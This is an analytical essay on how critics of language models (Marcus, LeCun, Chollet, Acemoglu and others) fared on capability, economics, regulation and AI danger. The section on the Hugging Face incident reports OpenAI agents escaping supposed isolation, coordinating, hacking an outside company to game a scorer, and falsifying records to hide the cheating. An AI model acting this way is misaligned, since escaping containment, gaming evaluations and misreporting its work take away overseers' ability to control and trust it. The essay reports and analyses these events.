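Marcus can answer that he never required the symbols to be inside the network. In his 2022 essay he asked for deep learning and symbols together, and a model that runs code fits that description. But the description is too broad. If any conventional software makes a system neurosymbolic, GPT-3 already was in 2020, since ordinary programs passed it prompts and displayed its answers. The term is more useful if the software has to do part of the reasoning. Lean and the programs that Astra wrote for the maze game would then count, but a permission system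 would not.

Critics who say that tools don't count as part of a language model can discount many recent successes. They still have to explain the results without tools:

| Earlier claim | What success with tools shows | Strongest contrary result without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: AI needs symbols alongside neural networks | Supports him if the tools do part of the reasoning | The unit distance proof, if OpenAI's account is accurate |
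| Kambhampati: language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves | Supports his advice to use outside checkers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's long plans |
| LeCun: errors make long answers almost certain to fail | Little, because tests can catch the errors | The same long plans |
| Chollet: language models cannot work out a new skill | Partly supports him if the model writes a program for each problem, as he expected | Scores of up to 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup |

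Counting the tools as part of the language model makes these claims harder to defend, but it doesn't support the opposite prediction, that scaling alone would be enough. A coding agent that depends on tests and reasoning training isn't evidence of what a larger model would have done without them.

None of this should matter much for Marcus's bet with Brundage, because the terms allow some tailoring for each task. If a model with a harness writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code, that should count as a success for Brundage even if Marcus calls the system neurosymbolic.

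## From what AI can do to what it is worth

A coding agent can fix a program and still cost more than the repair is worth. Since 2023, critics of language models have put more weight on cost, reliability and profit. They often merge three separate claims: that the models aren't useful, that the companies selling them won't profit, and that investors are paying too much for the shares.

Any of these can be true without the others. Airlines are useful, but competition has for long periods kept many of them from making much money. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was profitable for most of the years after the dot-com crash, but its shares did not regain their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

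### Who changed the objection

Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, made an economic argument from the start. In the bank's June 2024 report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, he asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, since companies were planning to spend about that much on it. He argued that even the early internet replaced expensive ways of doing things with cheaper ones. Amazon, for example, could undercut bookshops because it had no shops to run. He thought generative AI was too expensive for the cheap labour it would replace, and he doubted that its costs would fall far enough.

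Covello also said that the technology wasn't designed to solve complex problems, which now looks wrong. His argument about cost looks partly right. The price of a given result has dropped very quickly. About a year and a half after o3 set an expensive record on Chollet's first test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat it at negligible cost. But customers now give the models much longer jobs, so their bills haven't fallen.

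Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, has also criticized AI on financial grounds since early 2024. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), he wrote that to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to raise more money than any startup in history and make a major technical breakthrough. Two years later, OpenAI is still in business. It raised record sums, and reasoning models arguably count as the breakthrough, so Zitron was more accurate about what OpenAI needed than about how much it would struggle to get it.

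Marcus had been criticising the technology for years before he made an economic case against it. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) dates that case to August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out, when he published an essay asking whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. He kept his earlier criticism and added the economic objection to it. In an October 2025 talk quoted by R&D World, he said that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. The two objections are connected, because the bet fails if he is right about the models' limits.

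Kambhampati's group came closer to changing its objection. When o1 did well on the group's planning tests, the group began to stress cost, which had not been its reason for saying language models couldn't plan.

### Acemoglu's 0.7%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had studied automation for years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would add to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His formula is:

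*productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving*

The share and the saving each come from two other numbers, so the calculation has four inputs:

| Input | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could speed up, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 1.2% |
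| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | About 53.5% | 0.66% |

This gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because some tasks have no clear measure of success, which should make them harder for AI to learn.

The 19.9% comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the number is probably too low now.

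The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, such as a camera system that inspects food in a bakery. A business had to pay to develop a system for its own task, and for most tasks the wages saved would not have covered the cost. The developer of a language model spreads the development cost over millions of customers, who pay only for what they use. Those customers still have to connect the model to their own data and check its work, so the figure for language models should be below 100%, but there is little reason to expect it to match the figure for computer vision.

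The 27% is the average of the results from two early experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Both experiments used models from before GPT-4. But later experiments, including one in which AI slowed people down, show that a better model doesn't always save more time.

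The gain stays small even with more generous values for the doubtful inputs. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, it would be 1.4%. If the labour saving were also 40%, it would be 2.1%, or about 0.2% a year. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) used the same formula with inputs from other studies and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. In the same report as Covello's interview, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs predicted a 9% rise in productivity over ten years. He expected AI to automate about a quarter of all work tasks, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%.

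The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu did not expect AI to produce enough of these within ten years to matter. That guess was reasonable in 2024 but looks less so now that models have disproved a conjecture by Erdős and helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Still, proofs don't raise economic output by themselves, and turning a discovery in chemistry or medicine into a product usually takes years.

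The journal version, from January 2025, kept the estimate, and Acemoglu doesn't seem to have published a new one since. The estimate covers the decade to about 2034, so it could still turn out to be roughly right, but his inputs no longer give much reason to treat 0.66% as an upper limit.

### Factories and electric motors

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why a capable technology can take so long to affect the economy. They separate four steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and companies start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work to get the full benefit. The last two steps depend on how fast people, companies and laws can change, so a better model does little to speed them up.

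Their main example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained very little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory so that materials could move through it in the best order. Brooks makes a similar argument from his experience with robots.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of users. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

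Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have clarified their thesis that AI is a normal technology more than they have revised it. In September 2025 they explained in a guide to their essay that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were also normal technologies in their sense. That November they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world very soon. Both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that an AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. The second point limits the thesis, because it makes the forecast of slow change depend partly on a forecast about capability.

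*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which the two wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others, tested whether 14 models performed consistently when a task was repeated or slightly changed. Reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Companies can't hand over a job to an agent that only sometimes succeeds at it, so this slower improvement helps explain why adoption has lagged behind test scores.

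How AI agents performed in 2025 fits the thesis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes ChatGPT Agent trying for fourteen minutes to choose an item from a menu on a property website, without success. He found that agents for other kinds of work had not matched the success of coding agents. Marcus told him that developers were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models would never deliver what Altman had promised.

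Software development has changed faster than the thesis implies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*, Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Anthropic makes coding agents, so it isn't a typical company, but its example shows how quickly an organisation can rearrange its work when its staff understand the tool and can test the results. If ordinary companies made similar changes in accounting or law within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the speed of change.

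### Faster typing, slower shipping

The best evidence on usefulness comes from experiments that assign access to AI at random. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

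The slowdown applies to experts working on familiar code with the models of early 2025. That the programmers misjudged their own speed matters more widely, because many claims about AI's usefulness rely on people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

METR repeated the experiment later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with a margin of error that also included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others held back the tasks where they thought AI would help most. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but no equally reliable estimate has replaced it.

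Finishing a task faster also doesn't guarantee better software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted the coding tool Cursor, using similar projects without Cursor to allow for other changes. The adopters added far more code for the first month or two, then returned to about their old pace. Warnings from code-checking software rose by about 30% and the code became about 40% more complex, and both increases lasted. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because projects that adopt a new tool may differ from those that don't in ways the comparison misses, but it covers a longer period.

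Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether AI's effect on coding carried through to software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Code isn't worth much until it is released and people want it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, because reviewing, testing and finding customers still take time even when writing code is faster.

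Surveys of companies show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The figures are self-reported, and "any effect" could be tiny.

In a November interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that pointed to limited productivity gains so far. An earlier survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), whose team included economists from the Bank, covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% said AI had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If they are right, the gain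 in three years will be twice what Acemoglu expected in ten, though the experience of METR's programmers shows that such expectations can be wrong.

The more famous claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail deserves much less weight. Newspapers around the world reported it in August 2025, citing *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at MIT. The report drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders at conferences and a review of about 300 public announcements. It found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put such a tool into successful use. By those figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. About 40% of organisations had put general chatbots into use. The project also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the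 report recommended agents that learn from their users as the solution.

This evidence suggests that the models save time on many tasks, so it does not support the claim that they are useless. It also suggests that organisations lose much of the gain before it reaches a customer, and that the effect on the whole economy has so far been small.

### An $81 billion loss that was mostly not cash

In August 2023, Marcus doubted that generative AI would ever earn much. He wrote that its revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the trillions investors were counting on might never come.

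Anthropic's accounts are now public because it sold shares in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the full-year figures, and CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026) adds the latest ones. US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in an IPO filing, but not those for part of a year.

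| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $8.3 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $42 billion | Yes |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.26 billion | About $104 billion | No |

The net losses are alarming but are a poor measure of how the business is doing. When the filing appeared in October, headlines such as TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) gave the loss for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from notes and other agreements that investors could convert into shares. As investors valued Anthropic more highly, these agreements also rose in value, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss to the company.

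The operating loss is a better measure, because it compares sales with the cost of running the company. It shrank from 184% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about 4% a year later. Spending on computing nearly quadrupled over the same period, to $8.9 billion, but revenue grew fourteenfold. Marcus is still correct that Anthropic loses money, but his argument that training and running the models leave "very little room for profits" is harder to reconcile with the company already being close to breaking even.

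OpenAI hasn't published audited accounts, so its figures come from executives and leaks. Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026), which relays reports by The Wall Street Journal and others, puts OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter at about $10 billion, with large operating losses. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter. Marcus correctly predicted in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead because every company was using similar methods and data, and that this would lead to price wars.

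OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, a figure that projects current sales over a full year. That was about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. The Journal put much of the blame on a weak start for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

Anthropic has also committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing over several years, and OpenAI about $750 billion up to 2030. At their present rates of revenue, Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue and OpenAI's equal 15. Both companies are betting that their sales will keep growing quickly. If growth stopped, a company that now nearly breaks even could soon be losing money heavily.

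Sales may also be less secure than the totals suggest. *Anthropic Said to Postpone IPO to Just Before Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, indicating that the top 1% of customers supply 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the biggest customers are themselves AI companies. Two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at one point in 2025.

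The revenue undermines one step in Marcus's reasoning, that unreliable models would earn little. He still considers the models unreliable, but customers now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for them. People will evidently pay for a tool that makes mistakes if they can catch the mistakes easily, as programmers often can.

### The WeWork of AI

WeWork rented office buildings on long leases and let out desks by the month. Investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019, but it had to withdraw its share offering that September after they saw its accounts. It went public through a merger in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

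Marcus has long said that OpenAI might become the WeWork of AI. On 10 June 2026, as he recalls in *The month Generative AI lost its mojo* (2026), he wrote that he would "not be surprised" if OpenAI's share offering fell apart, as WeWork's had. About two weeks later, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and the company now doesn't plan to sell shares before 2027. In October, Marcus extended the comparison to the other leading AI companies in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026). He returned to it in the November interview and asked what would happen to Nvidia if OpenAI had to sell itself cheaply to a company like Microsoft.

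The comparison with WeWork is strongest on contract length, because OpenAI has promised to pay for computing for years while most of its customers can leave at short notice. But WeWork's sales never grew nearly as fast as OpenAI's, and OpenAI reportedly has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. A postponed share offering is also weak evidence by itself. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) lists several data-centre companies that delayed or withdrew their offerings in the autumn, when interest rates were rising.

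Anthropic's offering counts against the October version. The company postponed it more than once but went ahead on 19 November at $83 a share, above the range it had first announced. Unlike WeWork's offering, which collapsed when investors saw the company's accounts, Anthropic's drew orders for several times as many shares as were on sale after investors had seen its accounts.

A few weeks of share prices can settle little about what AI is worth. On 13 November Marcus wrote that Nvidia was down 29% over six months, Oracle 35% and CoreWeave 54%, and that this looked like a bubble popping. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed below the offer price within a week, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* called a losing trade. By 3 December they had reached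 a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The next day, news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target sent AI shares down around the world. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

That last episode supports Marcus's warning in June that trouble at OpenAI would spread to Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave (Stan, 2026, *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*). Investors seem to treat OpenAI's sales as a sign of how much computing the whole industry will buy. The earlier falls are harder to count in his favor, because higher interest rates and a brief change of chief executive at Nvidia were also unsettling the market.

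Whether the shares cost too much depends almost entirely on future growth. When Anthropic's shares were near $83, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. If it eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors paid 25 times its profits, as they might for a successful mature company, it would be worth about six times its sales. Sales would therefore have to grow more than sixfold to justify the price. That is possible, because Anthropic's revenue has recently grown thirteenfold in a year, but it is far from certain, because OpenAI's growth stopped for two months without warning.

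Marcus could make his economic forecast easier to judge by saying what revenue or profit would prove him wrong, and by when. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts if it sells shares in 2027. Those accounts should show whether its operating loss is shrinking, as Anthropic's did, and how much of the $750 billion it would still owe if its customers' spending stopped growing.

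## What the critics say about danger and regulation

Marcus and LeCun agree that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but they disagree about regulation. In 2024 Marcus urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophes, while LeCun campaigned against it. The governor vetoed the bill.

The other critics' views on danger are just as hard to predict from their views on capability:

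| Critic | Expects AGI soon? | Main danger named | Policy supported | Change from 2022 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Not by the end of 2027 | Unreliable systems with too much power | A regulator, liability, a pause on untrustworthy AI | From hoping for a regulator to demanding a boycott and a recall |
| Bender, Gebru and co-authors | Reject the idea | What companies do to workers, data and public information | Disclosure, accountability, privacy and labour rights | Little, except that Margaret Mitchell now opposes fully autonomous agents |
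| LeCun | Not from language models | A few companies controlling AI | Rules for products, none for research | Little |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No | Accidents, misuse, concentrated power | Stronger defences throughout society | Set out the policy in detail in 2025 |
| Melanie Mitchell | No | Trusting systems that nobody understands | Openness and better tests | Little |
| Chollet | Early 2030s | Algorithms that manipulate people | User control over those algorithms | Expects AGI sooner, without becoming more alarmed in public |

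Sutton fits neither camp. He told Patel that machines will eventually surpass people and gain power, and that we could choose to see them as our offspring and be proud of them. But he doesn't think language models are the way to build such machines.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It warned about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. Elon Musk and Gary Marcus were among those who signed it.

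In an essay that month, Marcus wrote that he was worried about what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but has many users and a lot of access to the world. He wasn't worried about superintelligence in the near term.

This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the models are. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong does little damage if few people use it and someone checks its answers. As more people rely on it and companies let it act without approval, the damage can grow even if it becomes more accurate. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day and one in 10,000 contains dangerous medical advice, or 100 a day. If its successor is ten times as safe but gives a hundred times as many answers, the number rises to 1,000.

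Marcus's 2023 warnings about AI have had a mixed record. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, an AFP story, reports his fear that elections would go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor later looked at 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

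In a May 2023 interview with Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, Marcus warned that AutoGPT, an early system in which one bot got another to write code, would create security holes because it didn't understand security. AI agents did cause security problems three years later, but partly because they had become good at finding holes people had left.

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March that the "powerful digital minds" in the letter were imaginary. They said the real harms came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate.

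They were right that the letter did little about existing harms. A pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on the market. But rules written for chatbots and image generators may not cover a program that acts on its own. In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they give up control. Mitchell still defends the parrot phrase, so her view of language models has changed little, even though this policy proposal went further than her earlier ones.

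### From a regulator to a recall

In May 2023 Marcus testified at a US Senate hearing beside OpenAI's Sam Altman. TerraDaily reports that Marcus argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, and that Altman liked the idea too. A month earlier, Marcus had proposed a global nonprofit regulator in the TED talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023).

He told the senators that AI should go through a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines. An agency would then monitor products in use and could order companies to withdraw them. He also asked for public funding for research into more trustworthy AI.

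The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a particular condition, whereas a language model has many uses and its developer may replace it within months. Monitoring after release suits language models better than testing before it, because many problems appear only when people start using them.

Marcus's 2024 book "Taming Silicon Valley" added demands for legal liability, rights over personal data and independent oversight. Most of the dangers it lists, such as defamation, fake pornography and cybercrime, don't require AGI.

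Congress did not create the agency. In May 2026 Marcus co-wrote a commentary, listed by Fortune, whose title said that the US had 1,200 AI bills and "no good test for any of them". In a post from around the same time, which Twyman quotes in *Is AI Already Conscious?*, he called generative AI a net negative for society outside coding and a few other fields.

By September, Marcus had lost faith in the government. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) complained that nothing substantial had come to a vote since his testimony. He called for a public boycott and for a pause on building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI". AI safety researchers usually use "incorrigible" for a system that resists correction, but Marcus uses it for any AI that people can't trust or align with human values. He opposes a permanent ban, and he proposes making a deal with China to address worries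 about it.

On 5 October, Gary Marcus warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Five days later, after an incident at Anthropic, he wrote *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), which compared the agents to cars with defective brakes. He dismissed the Trump administration's request for more disclosure, saying it was like asking criminals to report their crimes every month.

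Marcus's policy proposals have become much more drastic, while his claim about reliability has stayed the same. He wrote in September that language models were untrustworthy in 2022 and still are. But companies have since given them access to the internet, and he no longer expects Congress to act.

Marcus's proposals have practical problems. A consumer boycott would probably hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses. A recall would cover products on the market, but the agents in the best-known incident of 2026 were still inside OpenAI's training and testing environments. His proposed pause on building such systems would cover those agents, but it would be much harder to enforce.

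### Extinction and catastrophe

The call for a boycott came during an uproar over whether AI could cause human extinction. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

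Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*, wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found Coxon's post a disconcerting and plausible account of how people in the laboratories think. These judgements are compatible because Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, could describe what his colleagues believed whether or not they were right. A company that keeps building something its own staff think could kill everyone is reckless even if the staff are mistaken.

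Marcus said that his "p(doom)" is low and his "p(dystopia)" is high. "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction. He thinks people are too scattered, genetically diverse and resilient for machines to kill them all. But he takes lesser catastrophes seriously, including engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure and wars that start with AI-generated disinformation.

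In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill everyone, and that nobody had described one convincingly. The usual reply is that we can be sure a grandmaster will beat a weak chess player without knowing which moves the grandmaster will use. But a grandmaster starts with everything needed to win, while a machine would have to acquire weapons, factories and knowledge that may come only from experiments. Marcus's argument makes extinction look less likely, but it does much less to rule out a disaster that kills millions.

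Marcus also accuses "Doomers" of making the AI companies richer, because investors take each warning as proof that the technology is powerful. He counts the pause letter, which he signed, among their publicity successes. The accusation is hard to test because Anthropic's very fast revenue growth could also have attracted investors.

His more useful point is that talk of extinction can crowd out discussion of other dangers. Talking Points Memo, a news site, gives the example of an AI system taking over the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking out its operators. This would be catastrophic but wouldn't threaten human survival, and engineers can plan for it now.

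### Research, products and defences

LeCun wants governments to regulate products and leave research alone. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that debating extinction was premature until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat. He suspected that big companies wanted rules on research to keep out competitors, especially those that publish their models openly. His employer at the time, Meta, published its models, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

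He is no more confident than Marcus that language models are safe. In the slides where he argued that errors compound, he also called the models "not controllable". He proposes a different design, in which a system plans its actions subject to built-in safety objectives. If he is right about today's models, there is a strong case for strict rules on the products made from them, which his position allows. The incident at OpenAI is a bigger problem for his distinction between products and research, because it did damage before there was a product to regulate.

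In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means making society harder to harm, for example by fixing weak software, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such limits will be hard to enforce as models become cheaper to build. They also argue that the limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else unprepared if a dangerous model got out anyway.

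Their approach works well against phishing emails. A model asked to write a message from a bank can't easily tell whether the request comes from the bank or a thief, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. The approach works less well when attackers improve faster than defenders can fix weaknesses. Restricting a model for a few months could then give defenders time to catch up, so the two policies would complement each other.

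### When agents broke into outside systems

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and many of them helped break into Hugging Face. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* says that 30% to 40% of the agents' test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. After working out how the test generated its answers, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a scorer would judge what they had done, although no such scorer existed.

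Other incidents soon came to light. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), Marcus relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. He thought some might have been illegal.

Marcus blamed OpenAI for the incident. Dwarkesh Patel's account of it had described the agents as "civilizations", and in a post about that account Marcus endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that they were software with no feelings or wishes. Seth feared that such language would distract people from how laxly OpenAI had tested and isolated the agents. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus responded to a New York Times report that executives had ignored two employees' concerns about monitoring. He called for OpenAI to replace its management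 and for courts to hold the board liable if it did nothing.

He also wrote that the so-called rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that language models don't follow instructions reliably. Nobody had programmed the agents to break into another company. According to Social Europe, training had reinforced the hacking and coordination, so the agents started again after staff wiped their communication channels. OpenAI is still responsible for rewarding the wrong behaviour and failing to contain it.

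Social Europe itself concludes that the agents had no real agency, because they never chose a goal of their own. The journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further. He argues that the agents weren't properly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server, and that alarmed commentators had repeated the industry's story about how powerful its products are. But a break-in can also follow a logical path. An investor whom Marcus quotes noted that the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in public code. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences like cancelling those keys, which would have closed one way in to any intruder.

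### Does serious danger require human-level intelligence?

LeCun and Coxon disagree about nearly everything, but both associate the greatest danger with machines at least as intelligent as people. LeCun concludes that there is little to fear yet, whereas Coxon is alarmed because he expects such machines soon.

Many serious harms don't require general intelligence. In 2012 a faulty update to ordinary trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. In 2018 Chollet wrote that his main worry about AI was social networks that learn what each user responds to and use it to steer opinions. The OpenAI agents didn't need general intelligence either, and even the leading models of late 2026 failed Epoch AI's trial on office work.

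These examples also count against part of Marcus's proposed solution. He wants developers to return to deterministic AI, meaning systems that always give the same output for the same input, and says that search and recommendation engines have never broken out of a sandbox. That is true, but Knight Capital's software was conventional, and Chollet was worried about recommendation engines. People need software that does what they intend, and determinism doesn't ensure this. A language model can be made nearly deterministic by always choosing its most probable next token, but it will then repeat its mistakes.

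Marcus is right that a system doesn't have to be brilliant to be dangerous, but he goes too far when he says the problem is unreliability and not intelligence. GPT-3 was far less reliable than the models of 2026 and never broke into anything. The newer agents were dangerous because they combined skill at hacking with behaviour that nobody wanted. If the models stay as unreliable as Marcus thinks they are, he has more reason to worry as they become more capable.

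Melanie Mitchell offered a different kind of reassurance in 2019, when she doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see what people want. She and LeCun argued the sceptical side in a 2023 public debate about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The OpenAI agents were nowhere near superintelligent, so they don't settle the matter, but they are evidence against relying on her argument. Some tried to falsify their own records to hide the cheating, and a few refused to take part and called the break-in unethical. Most of the agents carried on even though the model could evidently represent what the testers would object to.

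None of this shows that AI could cause extinction without human-level intelligence. The Hugging Face incident caused no known deaths, and killing everyone would take far more planning and physical power than stealing data. Marcus told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic way for extinction to happen, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

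### Calls to slow down

After Coxon's resignation, the heads of several AI companies said that development needed to slow down. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give outside evaluators the same access to the laboratories as employees. He also wanted companies and governments to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators this access. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Pacing 2.0* on 3 December that Amodei had proposed, in a second essay, a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors.

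The critics haven't united behind these calls. Marcus wants the companies to stop deploying untrustworthy systems, which is a much stronger demand. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called Marcus's boycott a good start and suggested that Congress act next. LeCun and Bender still dismiss the warnings of extinction.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that the sudden agreement among rival executives has drawn scepticism. Critics can support outside evaluators without trusting the executives' motives or sharing their fears. Evaluators with real access could have investigated the monitoring concerns that OpenAI's executives ignored. But unless they were allowed to publish their findings, the public would still depend on the companies to disclose them.
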